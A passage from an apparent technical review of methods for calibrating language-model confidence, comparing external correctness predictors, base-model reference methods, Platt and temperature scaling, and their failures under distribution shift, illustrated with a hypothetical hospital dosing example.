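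The division only works if the ranking carries over to new datasets, because this kind of correction cannot repair a poor ranking. TriviaQA is a fairly easy test because P(True) already ranked the answers well without any training, and because both datasets mostly test factual knowledge, so the predictor can often check an answer against facts it has learned. The separate classifiers that Damani and colleagues trained on HotpotQA had an average AUROC of only about 0.6 on six unfamiliar datasets. MMLU's range of subjects, the use of eight models' records and the choice of test could each explain why the predictor did better on TriviaQA, and neither study separates their effects.

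The shared predictor was clearly useful for deciding when to defer on MMLU. With errors among accepted answers held to 5%, it gave 30.0% more coverage than Llama3-70B's own probabilities and 10.8% more than a predictor trained on Llama3-70B alone. It took about an eighth of a second per answer.

Xiao and colleagues also tried a version that needs no training. For each new answer, they retrieved the five most similar graded answers from a database and showed them to a language model, which estimated the probability that the new answer was correct. When Qwen3-32B judged Gemma3-27B's answers, ECE fell from 0.166 to 0.119 and AUROC rose from 0.725 to 0.796. The smaller Qwen3-8B did not improve AUROC. A hospital could update this calibrator by adding graded answers to the database. But until the database included answers about newborns, the five retrieved examples would all concern adults.

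### A much smaller predictor

An external model can be smaller than the model it evaluates. Xia, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2025), in *Influences on LLM Calibration*, fine-tuned BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict whether answers from 12 models with 2 to 72 billion parameters were correct. They used four question-answering datasets and four prompt styles, with at most 2,000 training questions per dataset. One version of the predictor took a single model's answer as input, and another took answers from several models so that it could use disagreement between them as a sign of doubt.

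When Gemma2-27B was prompted to state its confidence, the number it wrote had an ECE of 0.512, and the probability it gave the words of its answer had an ECE of 0.445. The single-answer predictor had an ECE of 0.066, or 0.038 with focal loss, which puts more weight on examples the predictor gets badly wrong. No method was best in every case, but the single-answer predictor with focal loss was best most often.

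Better calibration did not always lead to better choices about which answers to accept. Xia and colleagues measured accuracy as a user accepts more answers, and took the area under that curve. With the same prompt, Gemma2-27B's own probabilities scored 0.704 and the single-answer predictor scored 0.596. When the prompt contained worked examples, the predictor did better, scoring 0.717 against 0.584. A small predictor can achieve a low ECE largely by learning how often a model is right on a dataset. Xia and colleagues trained and tested on the same datasets, so their results don't show whether such a predictor still works on different data.

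Platt scaling probably did badly in their results because it was poorly fitted. Adding it to the multi-answer predictor raised Gemma2-27B's ECE from 0.069 to 0.202 and its Brier score from 0.212 to 0.255. A Platt rule can always assign every answer the average accuracy, which gives a Brier score of at most 0.25. Xia and colleagues chose the parameters to minimise squared error, so a score above 0.25 suggests that the search stopped early or that the validation data differed from the test data. Their Platt-scaled word probabilities have the same problem, with a Brier score of 0.293, so the comparison makes scaling look weaker than it is.

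They also applied the sigmoid to the raw probability, as $\sigma(ap + b)$, instead of to its log-odds. Setting $a = 1$ and $b = 0$ would leave a score unchanged with log-odds, but no choice of $a$ and $b$ does that with raw probabilities, so the method distorts scores that are already well calibrated. This may also explain why Xiao and colleagues found that Platt scaling raised the ECE of their well-calibrated predictors by 0.013 on average, while temperature scaling lowered it by 0.003.

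### Borrowing confidence from the base model

All the methods described so far need graded answers. Two recent methods instead use the base model, which is the language model after pretraining but before its developers trained it to follow instructions and please users. Base models are often well calibrated, and the later training, called post-training, tends to make them overconfident, so the base model's probabilities could serve as a reference.

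Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, use the base model to fit a temperature. Their method, Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment (DACA), gives both models the same unlabelled multiple-choice questions. It then looks for the temperature that brings the post-trained model's probabilities closest to the base model's, using only questions on which both choose the same option. For one question, the loss is

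$$\mathcal{L}(T) = \mathbf{1}[\hat y_{\text{base}} = \hat y_{\text{post}}]\,\sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{\text{softmax}_i(z/T)},$$

where $p_i$ is the base model's probability for option $i$ and $z$ is the post-trained model's logits. The first factor is 1 when the models agree and 0 when they don't.

Questions on which the post-trained and base models disagree would distort the temperature fit. Suppose a question offers two possible doses, and the post-trained model chooses the first with confidence 0.95 while the base model gives it 0.40. No temperature can bring 0.95 below 0.5, so every such question pushes the temperature up. Luo and colleagues state that the best temperature is infinite whenever the base model gives the chosen option a probability below $1/k$, where $k$ is the number of options. This is exact for two options, but with more, the best temperature can be finite if the base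 model favors the post-trained model's second choice.

On these questions, the base model's confidence also applies to a different answer from the one the post-trained model chose. If a calibrated base model is right 60% of the time, its confidence averages 0.60. A post-trained model that copied those confidences but was right 70% of the time would be underconfident by 0.10.

Luo and colleagues fitted a separate temperature for each of MMLU's 57 subjects and compared the average ECE with that of ordinary temperature scaling, which used the correct answers.

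| Post-trained model | Uncorrected | DACA, no labels | Temperature scaling, with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.164 | 0.084 | 0.087 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.237 | 0.086 | 0.097 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 0.162 | 0.095 | 0.086 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.129 | 0.078 | 0.084 |

DACA did about as well as the labelled method, although each subject has only a small validation set, which limits what labels can add. The base model doesn't have to be an earlier version of the model being calibrated. DACA lowered the ECE of OpenAI's GPT-4o on medical entrance questions from 0.212 to 0.070 using Gemma-3-12B's base model as the reference. For open-ended questions, Luo and colleagues ask both models whether a given answer is correct and align their probabilities of "yes".

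In these experiments, DACA always fitted the temperature on questions from the same task it was then used for. This is a form of refitting, and it makes the method practical when there are many questions but few graders. The experiments therefore don't test whether a temperature fitted on one task works on another.

*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) discards the post-trained model's confidence. In the simpler of its two methods, the post-trained model writes an answer, and the base model reads the question and the answer. The confidence is the average probability the base model gives to the answer's tokens. This method needs no labels or fitting, but it requires running a second model for every answer.

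The method that needs less compute trains a linear map, $W h + b$, from the post-trained model's last hidden layer to the base model's. Training uses up to 10,000 questions, without their correct answers, and minimizes the squared distance between the mapped state and the base model's state on the same text. The base model's output layer then converts the mapped state into token probabilities. The post-trained model still writes the answer from its own unaltered states.

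For Llama-3.1-8B, the methods had these calibration errors:

| Confidence from | TriviaQA | NQ | WebQ | SQuAD | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-trained model's token probabilities | 0.173 | 0.453 | 0.383 | 0.526 | 0.107 |
| Base model reads the answer | 0.031 | 0.246 | 0.187 | 0.296 | 0.038 |
| Linear map | 0.039 | 0.249 | 0.209 | 0.313 | 0.034 |
| Temperature scaling, with labels | 0.023 | 0.046 | 0.093 | 0.091 | 0.031 |

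The borrowed confidence was much better calibrated than the original, but it was well calibrated only on TriviaQA and MMLU. On NQ (questions typed into Google) and SQuAD (questions written about Wikipedia passages), it was still off by 0.25 to 0.31. A base model is therefore not calibrated on everything, and without labels an overseer could not tell whether a new domain was more like the first two datasets or the last two.

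Tan and colleagues tested their linear map on shifted data by fitting it and the labelled temperature on each of the four free-form datasets, then applying both to the others. For Llama-3.1-8B, the map's ECE hardly changed, while the temperature's rose by 0.089 on average. The largest rise in the temperature's ECE across the three models they tested was 0.216. They attribute these rises to changes in accuracy between datasets, because a temperature fitted where the model is usually right leaves its confidence too high where it is usually wrong.

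However, temperature scaling started from a much lower error. Its average ECE across the four datasets in the table is 0.06, while the map's is 0.20. Adding the reported changes raises the transferred temperature's error to about 0.15, or 0.18 if the reported average includes cases where the two datasets were the same, while the map's stays at 0.20. So the map was more stable, but the transferred temperature was probably still better calibrated on average. Stability alone is a poor guide because a method that is equally wrong on every dataset would also be stable.

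### Predicting the correction

A different approach is to learn how the right temperature varies from task to task. Thermometer, which Maohao Shen and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a small auxiliary network on labelled data from several tasks. The network then predicts a temperature for a new task from unlabelled questions, so the method can be used in a domain that has no labels. It relies on the new task resembling the old ones in the features the network has learned to use.

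Other researchers predict a separate temperature for each input. In *Adapting Language Models to Produce Good Class Probabilities for Classification Tasks*, Estienne, Vera and colleagues (2026) tested one such rule, which computes the temperature from the model's last-layer representation of the text. On five text-classification tasks, with fitting and test data from the same source, it did clearly worse than simple rules with an offset. After fine-tuning, it did no better than a single fixed temperature. A rule with more inputs can use more information, but it is also easier to fit badly when labels are few.

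Sicilia and Alikhani (2025), in *Adaptive Platt Scaling with Causal Interpretations for Self-Reflective Language Model Uncertainty Estimates*, use the model's self-reflection as the extra input. The model answers and then judges its answer, and the correction depends on how the judgement compares with the answer. Two answers with the same initial confidence can therefore get different corrected values, for instance if the model confirms one on review but not the other. This improved calibration on difficult reasoning questions. The analysis draws on domain adaptation theory, which studies how predictors carry over from one kind of data to another. But the two "domains" here are the model's first predictions and its later judgements, so the analysis doesn't address what happens when the subject of the questions changes.

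*Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) includes a way to refit a Platt rule without target labels. A teacher model predicts the probability that each answer to the new questions is right, and the rule's two parameters are fitted to these predictions. The tests covered six combinations of model and shift, with 500 labelled source questions and 500 unlabelled target questions for each method. Fitting the rule by squared error instead of cross-entropy gave better test results in 14 of 18 runs. With either loss, any mistakes the teacher makes about the new domain carry over to the rule.

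### Fine-tuning first, then correcting

Developers can both train a model and calibrate it from outside. Estienne and colleagues studied this combination on tasks such as sorting news articles by topic, where the confidence is the probability the model gives to a category. They scored that confidence by log loss, relative to a constant guess that states how common each category is. A score of 1 matches the constant guess, and higher scores are worse. Before any adaptation, Llama-3.2-1B scored above 1 on four of the five tasks, with a worst score of 2.24.

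Fine-tuning on labelled examples improved the model's decisions but left it overconfident. A temperature could correct that, but not if fitted on the examples used for fine-tuning. The model is already well calibrated on those, so the best temperature there is 1 and the correction does nothing. Setting aside separate data for the temperature leaves less for fine-tuning, so Estienne and colleagues used the following procedure:

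1. Fine-tune the model on 70% of the labelled examples.
2. Fit a temperature on the remaining 30%, which this model has not seen.
3. Fine-tune the original model again, this time on all the examples.
4. Apply the temperature from step 2 to the model from step 3.

This approach assumes that the two fine-tuned models are overconfident to a similar degree. In practice, it matched or beat every alternative on both decisions and probabilities, with training sets from 32 to 2,464 examples. The results were similar for Qwen2.5-7B.

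Without fine-tuning, the correction rule needed an offset because the model estimated poorly how common each category was. Fine-tuning fixed that, so a temperature alone was enough. In a new domain with different proportions, a developer would presumably need the offset again. Estienne and colleagues limit their conclusions to cases where the prompts and domain stay the same, and expect the probabilities to get worse when these change.

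Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, use post-hoc calibration to produce the training targets for a self-report. They measure how much a model's answers to each training question vary in meaning, convert these measurements into calibrated scores by Platt scaling, and then train the model to produce such scores itself. The model no longer has to generate several answers to estimate its uncertainty, but it also learns any errors in the Platt scaling.

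### Labels from the new domain

One objection to judging outside calibration by how well it performs after refitting is that an overseer in a new situation has no graded answers to refit it with. A hospital receiving its first question about a newborn has no graded answers about newborns. It would not yet have the equivalent of the 700 labels that rescued Xiao and colleagues' predictor on TriviaQA.

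Label-free methods only partly address this. DACA needs a set of questions from the new domain, which the hospital also lacks on the first day. The base model in *BaseCal* can estimate confidence on a single question immediately, but the hospital would have to trust that the model is calibrated on newborn doses, and the results on NQ and SQuAD give reason to doubt it.

The objection weakens over time, because the hospital can collect labels while using the model. A pharmacist who handles a deferred question can also grade the model's answer. But those labels cover only answers below the 0.9 threshold, and the dangerous answers are above it. To learn about those, the hospital would also have to send the pharmacist some confident answers.

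Collecting enough graded answers can be slow. If the true accuracy is about 70%, it takes roughly 84 graded answers to estimate it to within 10 percentage points with about 95% confidence. A hospital with 20 confident answers about newborns each week would need a little over four weeks if the pharmacist checked all of them, and about 42 weeks if the pharmacist checked one in ten. The hospital would also have to notice that newborn questions needed their own correction, because a rule based only on the confidence score cannot reveal this.

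The same labels could also correct a trained self-report. Once both scores are refit in the same way, the better choice depends mainly on which ranks answers better in the new domain. Xiao and colleagues' shared predictor beat a version of Qwen3-8B trained to judge its own answers, with an AUROC of 0.867 against 0.835, but this was on MMLU, which both had trained on. They did not compare it on unfamiliar data with a self-report trained by reinforcement learning, such as RLCR.

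## The case that neither survives an unknown shift

A hospital can refit a correction once it has graded the model's answers about newborns, but it has to act on the model's confidence before then. Some researchers argue that nobody should rely on a trained self-report or an outside calibrator until such labels are available. Calibration depends on both the model and the dataset, so a method fitted on one dataset isn't guaranteed to work on another. Afrin and Shihab conclude that moving a confidence score to a new task "requires target evidence or a defended transport assumption", meaning either labels from the new task or a good reason to think that the old relation between score and correctness still holds.

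### What a change in accuracy implies

Let $\pi$ be the share of right answers in a domain and $\mu$ the average confidence there, after any correction. Calibration error (CE) here means the exact quantity that ECE estimates from a sample. Afrin and Shihab prove that

$$\text{CE} \ge |\pi - \mu|.$$

When the gaps between confidence and accuracy are added with their signs, overconfidence in one place cancels underconfidence in another, and the total is $\pi - \mu$. Calibration error ignores the signs, so it is at least $|\pi - \mu|$. A model with average confidence 0.90 that is right 60% of the time therefore has a calibration error of at least 0.30, however its scores are spread.

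For a score whose average matches accuracy on the source ($s$), the error on the target ($t$) satisfies

$$\text{CE}_t \ge |\pi_t - \pi_s| - |\mu_t - \mu_s|.$$

Suppose accuracy falls from 0.90 on adults to 0.60 on newborns, while average confidence falls only from 0.90 to 0.85. The calibration error on newborns is then at least 0.25. Average confidence has to fall as far as accuracy does for the model to stay calibrated.

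That is necessary but not sufficient. Afrin and Shihab construct a source and two targets in which half the answers score 0.25 and half score 0.75.

| | Right at score 0.25 | Right at score 0.75 | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 25% | 75% | 50% | 0 |
| Target A | 25% | 75% | 50% | 0 |
| Target B | 75% | 25% | 50% | 0.50 |

Accuracy and average confidence are the same in all three, so someone monitoring only those two numbers would see no difference between the targets. In Target B the ranking has also reversed, with an AUROC of 0.25 instead of 0.75.

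### No guarantee without target labels

Two hypothetical hospitals follow different dosing guidelines for newborns. Nurses at both send the model the same questions, and it gives the same answers with the same confidence. By the local guideline, each answer has a 25% chance of being right at one hospital and a 75% chance at the other. A method given only graded answers about adults and ungraded questions about newborns has identical information at both hospitals, so it must assign the same probability $q$ at both. Its error is $|q - 0.25|$ at one hospital and $|q - 0.75|$ at the other. These add up to at least 0.5, so at least one of them is 0.25 or more. Assigning 0.5 gives an error of 0.25 at both hospitals, and any other value gives a larger error at one of them.

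Afrin and Shihab use these two rates to prove that no procedure with labelled source data and unlabelled target data can guarantee an error below 1/4. With rates of 0 and 1, the same argument raises the bound to 1/2, and a method that always states 0.5 never has a larger error than that. So without some assumption about the new domain, no method can have a lower worst-case error than one that always states 0.5.

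The theorem applies to trained self-reports as much as to scaling rules. A self-report may draw on the model's internal activations, but those depend only on the question and the model's weights, so they are the same at both hospitals. The same limit applies to an external correctness model. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer any of the three.

The proof also rules out only a guarantee. It allows every possible target, including ones where the correct answers have changed and nothing in the questions reveals the change. Real domains may be more regular. A language model's pretraining data may also include a lot about newborn doses, which is evidence about the target that source labels on adult doses don't contain.

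Several methods have still worked after a shift, without a guarantee that they would. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) applied Platt rules fitted on one dataset to another without refitting, and calibration improved for every pair of the three datasets tested. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that its method's formal guarantee doesn't hold under a shift, but when the language of the questions changed, the method had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.08, compared with 0.14 for token probabilities. Among trained self-reports, *CALIBER* (2026) had a lower ECE than the strongest rival method on two unfamiliar datasets.

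### Telling one shift from another

If we knew a model's accuracy on the target distribution, we could at least tell whether its average confidence was too high. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove that estimating this accuracy for an arbitrary classifier is also impossible without assumptions. Complete knowledge of the source distribution and the target's inputs is enough only if it also determines how labels depend on inputs in the target.

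One reason is that covariate shift and label shift can look identical from outside. Recall the model that gives a confidence of 0.95 on 60% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. When it is right 80% of the time, it gives 0.95 on 52% of all answers. In a new ward, that share drops to 36%. There are two explanations:

- The mix of questions has changed, but answers at each confidence level are as reliable as before. Those at 0.95 are still right 92% of the time and the rest 67% of the time, so overall accuracy is about 76%.
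- The rate of right answers has changed, but right and wrong answers get the same spread of scores as before. Accuracy is then 40%.

Both fit what the hospital can see exactly. Any method that gets one case right gets the other wrong.

Garg and colleagues nevertheless offer a method that often estimates target accuracy well. They choose a confidence threshold so that the share of source answers above it equals the source accuracy, then use the share of target answers above the same threshold as their estimate of target accuracy. On a range of image and text benchmarks, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. The researchers state that the method must still fail on some shifts.

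The same limit appears in conformal prediction, which outputs a set of possible answers meant to include the right one at a chosen rate. *Conformal Calibration Transfer* (2026) proves that if a method guarantees this rate on every target distribution (the data after the shift) without assumptions or target labels, its sets must in the worst case be too large to be useful. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) likewise finds that useful sets without target labels require a restriction on how labels depend on inputs in the target distribution.

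### When reweighting the source works

One such assumption does yield an exact correction. Suppose that the change is a covariate shift and that every kind of question in the target also occurs in the source. One can then weight each source example by how much more common its kind is in the target, $w(x) = p_t(x)/p_s(x)$. For any loss $\ell$, such as log loss or the squared error in the Brier score,

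$$\mathbb{E}_t[\ell] = \mathbb{E}_s[w(x)\,\ell].$$

Given enough data, a Platt rule fitted on importance-weighted source data is the rule one would have fitted on the target data.

In the earlier example of a new neonatal unit, the share of newborn questions among answers scored 0.95 rose from 5% to 80%, and accuracy at that score fell to 58%. Suppose the hospital had 400 graded answers at that score from before the change, 20 of them about newborns. Each newborn answer gets a weight of 0.80/0.05 = 16, and each adult answer gets 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21, which gives the correct 58%. But the estimate depends mostly on the 20 newborn answers, and the usual formula gives the 400 answers an effective sample size of only about 31. If the hospital had no graded answers about newborns, it could not make this correction.

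Under label shift, one reweights by the rate of right answers instead. *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (2023) shows how to estimate calibration error this way from unlabelled target data. The method assumes label shift and that every label in the target data also occurs in the source data.

Afrin and Shihab tested these corrections first on shifts they built from real scores, where they knew the right weights, and then on real changes of task. The figures are Brier scores on the target.

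| Shift | Plain Platt scaling | With estimated correction | With exact correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift, built to be severe | 0.324 | 0.256 | 0.257 |
| Label shift | 0.233 | 0.214 | 0.173 |
| Concept shift | 0.314 | 0.313 | 0.314 |
| Real change of task | 0.362 | 0.362 | unknown |

Each correction helped with the shift it was designed for, but nothing helped with concept shift. Importance weighting made no difference on real changes of task. To estimate the weights, Afrin and Shihab trained a classifier to tell source questions from target questions by their words, and it usually separated them perfectly. When it did, capping the extreme weights left all the source examples counting about equally. They note that describing the questions differently might have shown more overlap.

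### An audit of 1,176 transfers

The same study includes the largest direct test of whether scaling rules carry over. Afrin and Shihab used language models as judges. Each judge read a question, a reference answer and another model's answer, then wrote a score from 0 to 1 for how correct that model's answer was. The test used 40 questions from each of eight domains, including school mathematics, summarization and programming.

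Each transfer combines one judge with one ordered pair of domains. Eight judges with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters gave 448 transfers, four with 7 to 9 billion parameters gave 224, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 56. Repeating the first 448 with answers from a different model brought the total to 1,176.

In each transfer, Afrin and Shihab fitted a rule on 24 graded answers from the source and applied it to 24 from the target. For comparison, they also fitted rules on 16 other answers from the target. They counted a transfer as harmful if the corrected scores had a worse Brier score on the target than the raw ones. These are the results for the first 448 transfers:

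| Correction | Fitted on | Average change in Brier score | Harmful transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 24 source labels | −0.052 | 34% |
| Temperature scaling | 24 source labels | −0.147 | 13% |
| One shared temperature | 168 labels from the seven other domains | −0.163 | 17% |
| Platt scaling, adjusted for label shift | 24 source labels and unlabelled target scores | +0.023 | 49% |
| Platt scaling | 16 target labels | −0.136 | 12% |
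| Temperature scaling | 16 target labels | −0.171 | 9% |

Afrin and Shihab's abstract compares 34% harm for source-fitted Platt scaling with 9% for temperature scaling fitted on target labels, so both the rule and the data differ. Target labels reduced harm from 34% to 12% for Platt scaling, but only from 13% to 9% for temperature scaling, where the uncertainty ranges overlap heavily. Switching from Platt to temperature scaling without target labels reduced harm from 34% to 13%, so the choice of rule mattered about as much as the labels.

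Platt scaling probably transferred poorly because its offset reflects accuracy on the source. In about a fifth of the source fits, the slope fell to nearly zero, so almost every answer got the same score, equal to the source accuracy. If that accuracy was 90% and the target's is 20%, the scores overstate accuracy by 0.70. Temperature scaling has no offset, so at worst it moves scores too close to 0.5 or too far from it.

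Temperature scaling improved the scores, but even the best method in the table barely beat a constant prediction of 0.5, which would have a Brier score of 0.25. The raw scores had an average Brier score of 0.414. Temperature scaling fitted on source data brought the average to about 0.267, and 16 target labels brought it to 0.243. Much of the improvement therefore came from making extreme scores milder.

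Source-fitted Platt scaling seemed to do more harm to judges that started with better scores. For the four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters, it was harmful in 55% of transfers and raised the Brier score by 0.018 on average. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it raised the score by 0.052, while Platt scaling fitted on 16 target labels lowered it by 0.052 and was never harmful. Because Claude Sonnet 4.5 is only one judge, this result suggests a trend but does not establish it.

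Afrin and Shihab also asked whether the difference in accuracy between source and target could warn of a harmful transfer. The difference had a correlation of 0.25 with the change in Brier score under Platt scaling, with an uncertainty range that included zero. The correlation was 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers. They also turned their lower bound into a statistical test that proves a rule has failed. In simulations with 1,024 labels from each domain, the test detected only 13% of the failures. A hospital with a few target labels would do better to fit a new temperature on them than to test the old temperature.

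The audit used 24 test answers per transfer, so some of the harm is chance, and only the averages mean much. Most of the judges were small models. They scored another model's answer with a reference answer in view, which is a different task from recognizing that one's own answer may be wrong. Nobody had trained the judges to give accurate scores, so the audit is evidence against scaling rules but not against trained self-reports.

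For those, the comparable evidence is that RLCR's ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.21 on unfamiliar datasets. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a related signal, confidence predicted from a model's hidden states. The signal transferred between similar datasets, but inconsistently between factual recall, logical reasoning and mathematics.

Confidence thresholds have the same problem. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) set a threshold on one multiple-choice test and applied it to another. The Llama model answered 28.8% of the questions, compared with 69.5% when the threshold was set on the second test. A threshold transferred between two sets of open-ended questions rejected every answer, even with some target examples added. These thresholds failed by deferring too much, which is safer than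 accepting wrong answers but leaves most of the work to people.

A shift can also destroy the ranking. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) reports an AUROC of about 0.5 on biomedical questions that were much harder than the source questions. A scaling rule cannot fix this, even if it is fitted with labels from the target questions.

### Evidence from image models

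Researchers first documented these failures in models much older and smaller than today's language models. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) compared temperature scaling with several other methods on images, text and advertising data. The main image tests used 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths. Temperature scaling gave a low ECE on mildly distorted images, but ECE rose sharply as the distortion increased. Even then, it was lower than with no correction.

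Ovadia and colleagues tested post-hoc calibration on advertising data, where the task was to predict clicks. They simulated a shift by replacing some of the categories with random ones, and post-hoc calibration did worse than no correction. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks held up best overall, although every method got worse as the shift grew.

In newer image models, post-hoc calibration can increase calibration error when images are distorted. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that recent models were underconfident on ordinary photographs. Temperature scaling corrects this by raising their confidence, and it cut ConvNeXt's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016. But distortion lowers accuracy more than confidence, which already offsets some of the underconfidence, so raising confidence as well makes the model overconfident. Temperature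 scaling raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 at the second-highest level of distortion and by 0.034 at the highest, and more flexible corrections also worsened calibration at those levels. Two older models, ResNet and ViT, still benefited from correction on two naturally shifted image sets, though less on the harder one.

Source-fitted temperature scaling mostly helped in Afrin and Shihab's audit, possibly because their judges were badly overconfident. A temperature above 1 lowered their confidence, which was the right direction in most domains, even if the amount was wrong. The same method could worsen the calibration of a model that was underconfident on the source or already close to calibrated.

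If a model is already well calibrated on the source data, there is no error there from which to fit a correction. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 networks that turn images into features, with a simple classifier on top to label satellite and aerial images. They fitted each temperature on 400 clear images, then added simulated cloud. At the middle of five cloud levels, average accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.34. For networks trained on satellite or aerial images, ECE was 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after. For networks trained on everyday photographs, it was 0.241 before and 0.251 after. On clear images, ECE had been below 0.04 for both groups, so the best temperature was presumably close to 1.

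Lehmann and colleagues also replaced the simple classifier with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the uncertainty of its predictions. This roughly halved ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images, from about 0.036 to 0.108. An overseer would have to know which condition to expect before choosing between the two models.

### Learning from several domains

If one source domain is too narrow, a developer can use several. Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, do this in three steps:

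1. Fit a separate temperature on each known domain.
2. Train a linear regression to predict an input's domain temperature from the network's internal representation of that input.
3. Use the regression to choose a temperature for each new input.

On microscope images of cells from experiments that were not used to fit the method, one network had an ECE of 0.262 without correction, 0.138 with a single temperature and 0.053 with this method. On distorted photographs, the gain over a single temperature was smaller, with ECE falling from 0.057 to 0.046. The shared temperature in Afrin and Shihab's audit is simpler, since it gives every input the same correction.

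Yu and colleagues bound the error on a new domain by a sum of terms. The main ones are the error on the known domains, the distance between the new domain's inputs and the closest mixture of inputs from known domains, and a term that is small only if one correction suits both the known and new domains. Unlabelled data can help estimate the distance, but checking the last term requires labels from the new domain. A hospital with graded answers from cardiology, surgery and oncology could measure how unusual questions about newborns look, but that would not show whether the correction learned on the other wards still applied.

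Zou, Deng and Zheng (2023), in *Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble for Model Calibration under Distribution Shift*, need only one labelled dataset. They fit one calibrator on the ordinary source data and another on a hard version, made by discarding right answers until there are ten wrong ones for each right one. For a new dataset, they average the two calibrators' outputs, giving the ordinary one the weight

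$$\alpha = \frac{\text{average confidence on the new data}}{\text{average confidence on the source}}.$$

If average confidence falls from 0.90 to 0.60, the ordinary calibrator gets a weight of 0.67 and the hard one gets 0.33. Applying this weighting to temperature scaling lowered one network's ECE from 0.158 to 0.104 on sketches of familiar objects. ECE fell only from 0.426 to 0.381 on photographs that other researchers had picked because they fool image models.

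The method assumes that the new data's difficulty lies between the two extremes, and that average confidence indicates where in that range it falls. Zou and colleagues consider the first assumption safe in most cases, since the hard set corresponds to an accuracy of only 9%. The second is doubtful for language models that write their confidence as a number, since that number hardly changed with accuracy in Shen's tests. If average confidence went from 0.90 on adults to 0.88 on newborns, $\alpha$ would be 0.98, and the hospital would apply almost the same correction it had fitted on adults.

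## Does a model know more about its own errors than another model does?

A trained self-report and an external correctness model can both take the question and the answer as input. In principle, the self-report has an advantage only if the answering model has information about its own errors that an outsider lacks. Philosophers call this advantage privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses hunger as an example. People can tell they are hungry without observing their own behavior, but others have to infer it.

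The case for trained self-reports depends on models having private information about their own errors. If a model's activations reflect that it has stored a drug's newborn dose only weakly, it could report lower confidence before anyone has graded an answer about newborns. An outside predictor would have only the text and what it had learned from adult doses. If models have no such information, a self-report is an ordinary prediction of how hard a question is, and another model could learn to make the same prediction.

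### Testing for privileged access

The basic test trains two predictors of one model's errors on the same graded answers, one starting from that model and the other from a different model. The two models should be about equally capable, because a stronger second model can often work out the right answer itself.

Xiao and colleagues trained models of several sizes to judge Gemma3-4B's answers to MMLU questions. Gemma3-4B correctly classified 68.7% of its own answers as right or wrong, while the larger Gemma3-27B correctly classified 83.1% of them. Gemma3-4B could still have had private information about its errors, because the larger model's greater ability could outweigh that advantage. Similarly, a strong model may predict its own errors better than weaker models do only because it is better at predicting any model's errors.

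Closely matched models are hard to find, but researchers can have each of two models predict both models' errors. Let $s_{ij}$ be the AUROC when model $i$ predicts whether model $j$ is right. The average own-model advantage is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(s_{AA} - s_{BA}) + (s_{BB} - s_{AB})\big].$$

If A is simply the better predictor, its advantage raises the first difference and lowers the second by about the same amount, so the effect mostly cancels out.

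### The first attempt

Kadavath and colleagues tested this in 2022 with two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with the same architecture but different pretraining data. One was trained on four passes through a high-quality dataset, and the other on one pass through the same dataset mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. They trained each model to estimate P(IK) from its own results on TriviaQA, then looked at the test questions that only one model got right.

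| Questions | A's average P(IK) | B's average P(IK) |
|---|---|---|
| 650 that only A got right | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| 826 that only B got right | 0.408 | 0.477 |

Each model gave higher estimates on the questions it got right, but only by 0.05 to 0.07. With perfect self-knowledge, its average estimate would have been close to 1 on those questions and close to 0 on the ones only the other model got right.

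Even this small gap doesn't necessarily come from privileged access. A and B were each trained on grades of their own answers, so each could have learned which topics it tended to get right. Another model trained on the same grades could learn that too. To control for this, Kadavath and colleagues trained both models on A's grades and, separately, on B's. A and B predicted A's success equally well, with an AUROC of 0.863. B predicted its own success better than A did, with an AUROC of 0.872 against 0.846. Averaged over the two comparisons, the advantage of predicting one's own success was 0.013.

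### Larger models

Xiao and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison on MMLU with Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B. The predictor saw the target model's answer in one version and only the question in the other, where being able to answer the question correctly is less useful. Accuracy here is how often the predictor correctly predicted whether the target would be right.

| Predictor | Target | Accuracy, answer hidden | AUROC, answer hidden | Accuracy, answer shown | AUROC, answer shown |
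|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Llama | 77.6% | 0.747 | 80.7% | 0.788 |
| Qwen | Llama | 78.2% | 0.753 | 84.4% | 0.875 |
| Qwen | Qwen | 83.1% | 0.763 | 84.6% | 0.838 |
| Llama | Qwen | 82.8% | 0.732 | 84.4% | 0.784 |

With the answer hidden, Llama correctly predicted whether it would get a question right 77.6% of the time, and Qwen correctly predicted whether Llama would 78.2% of the time. Xiao and colleagues conclude from such results that models have little or no privileged information about their own correctness. But these accuracies are weak evidence, because Llama gets about 78.3% of MMLU questions right, so a predictor that always predicted "right" would do as well as either model.

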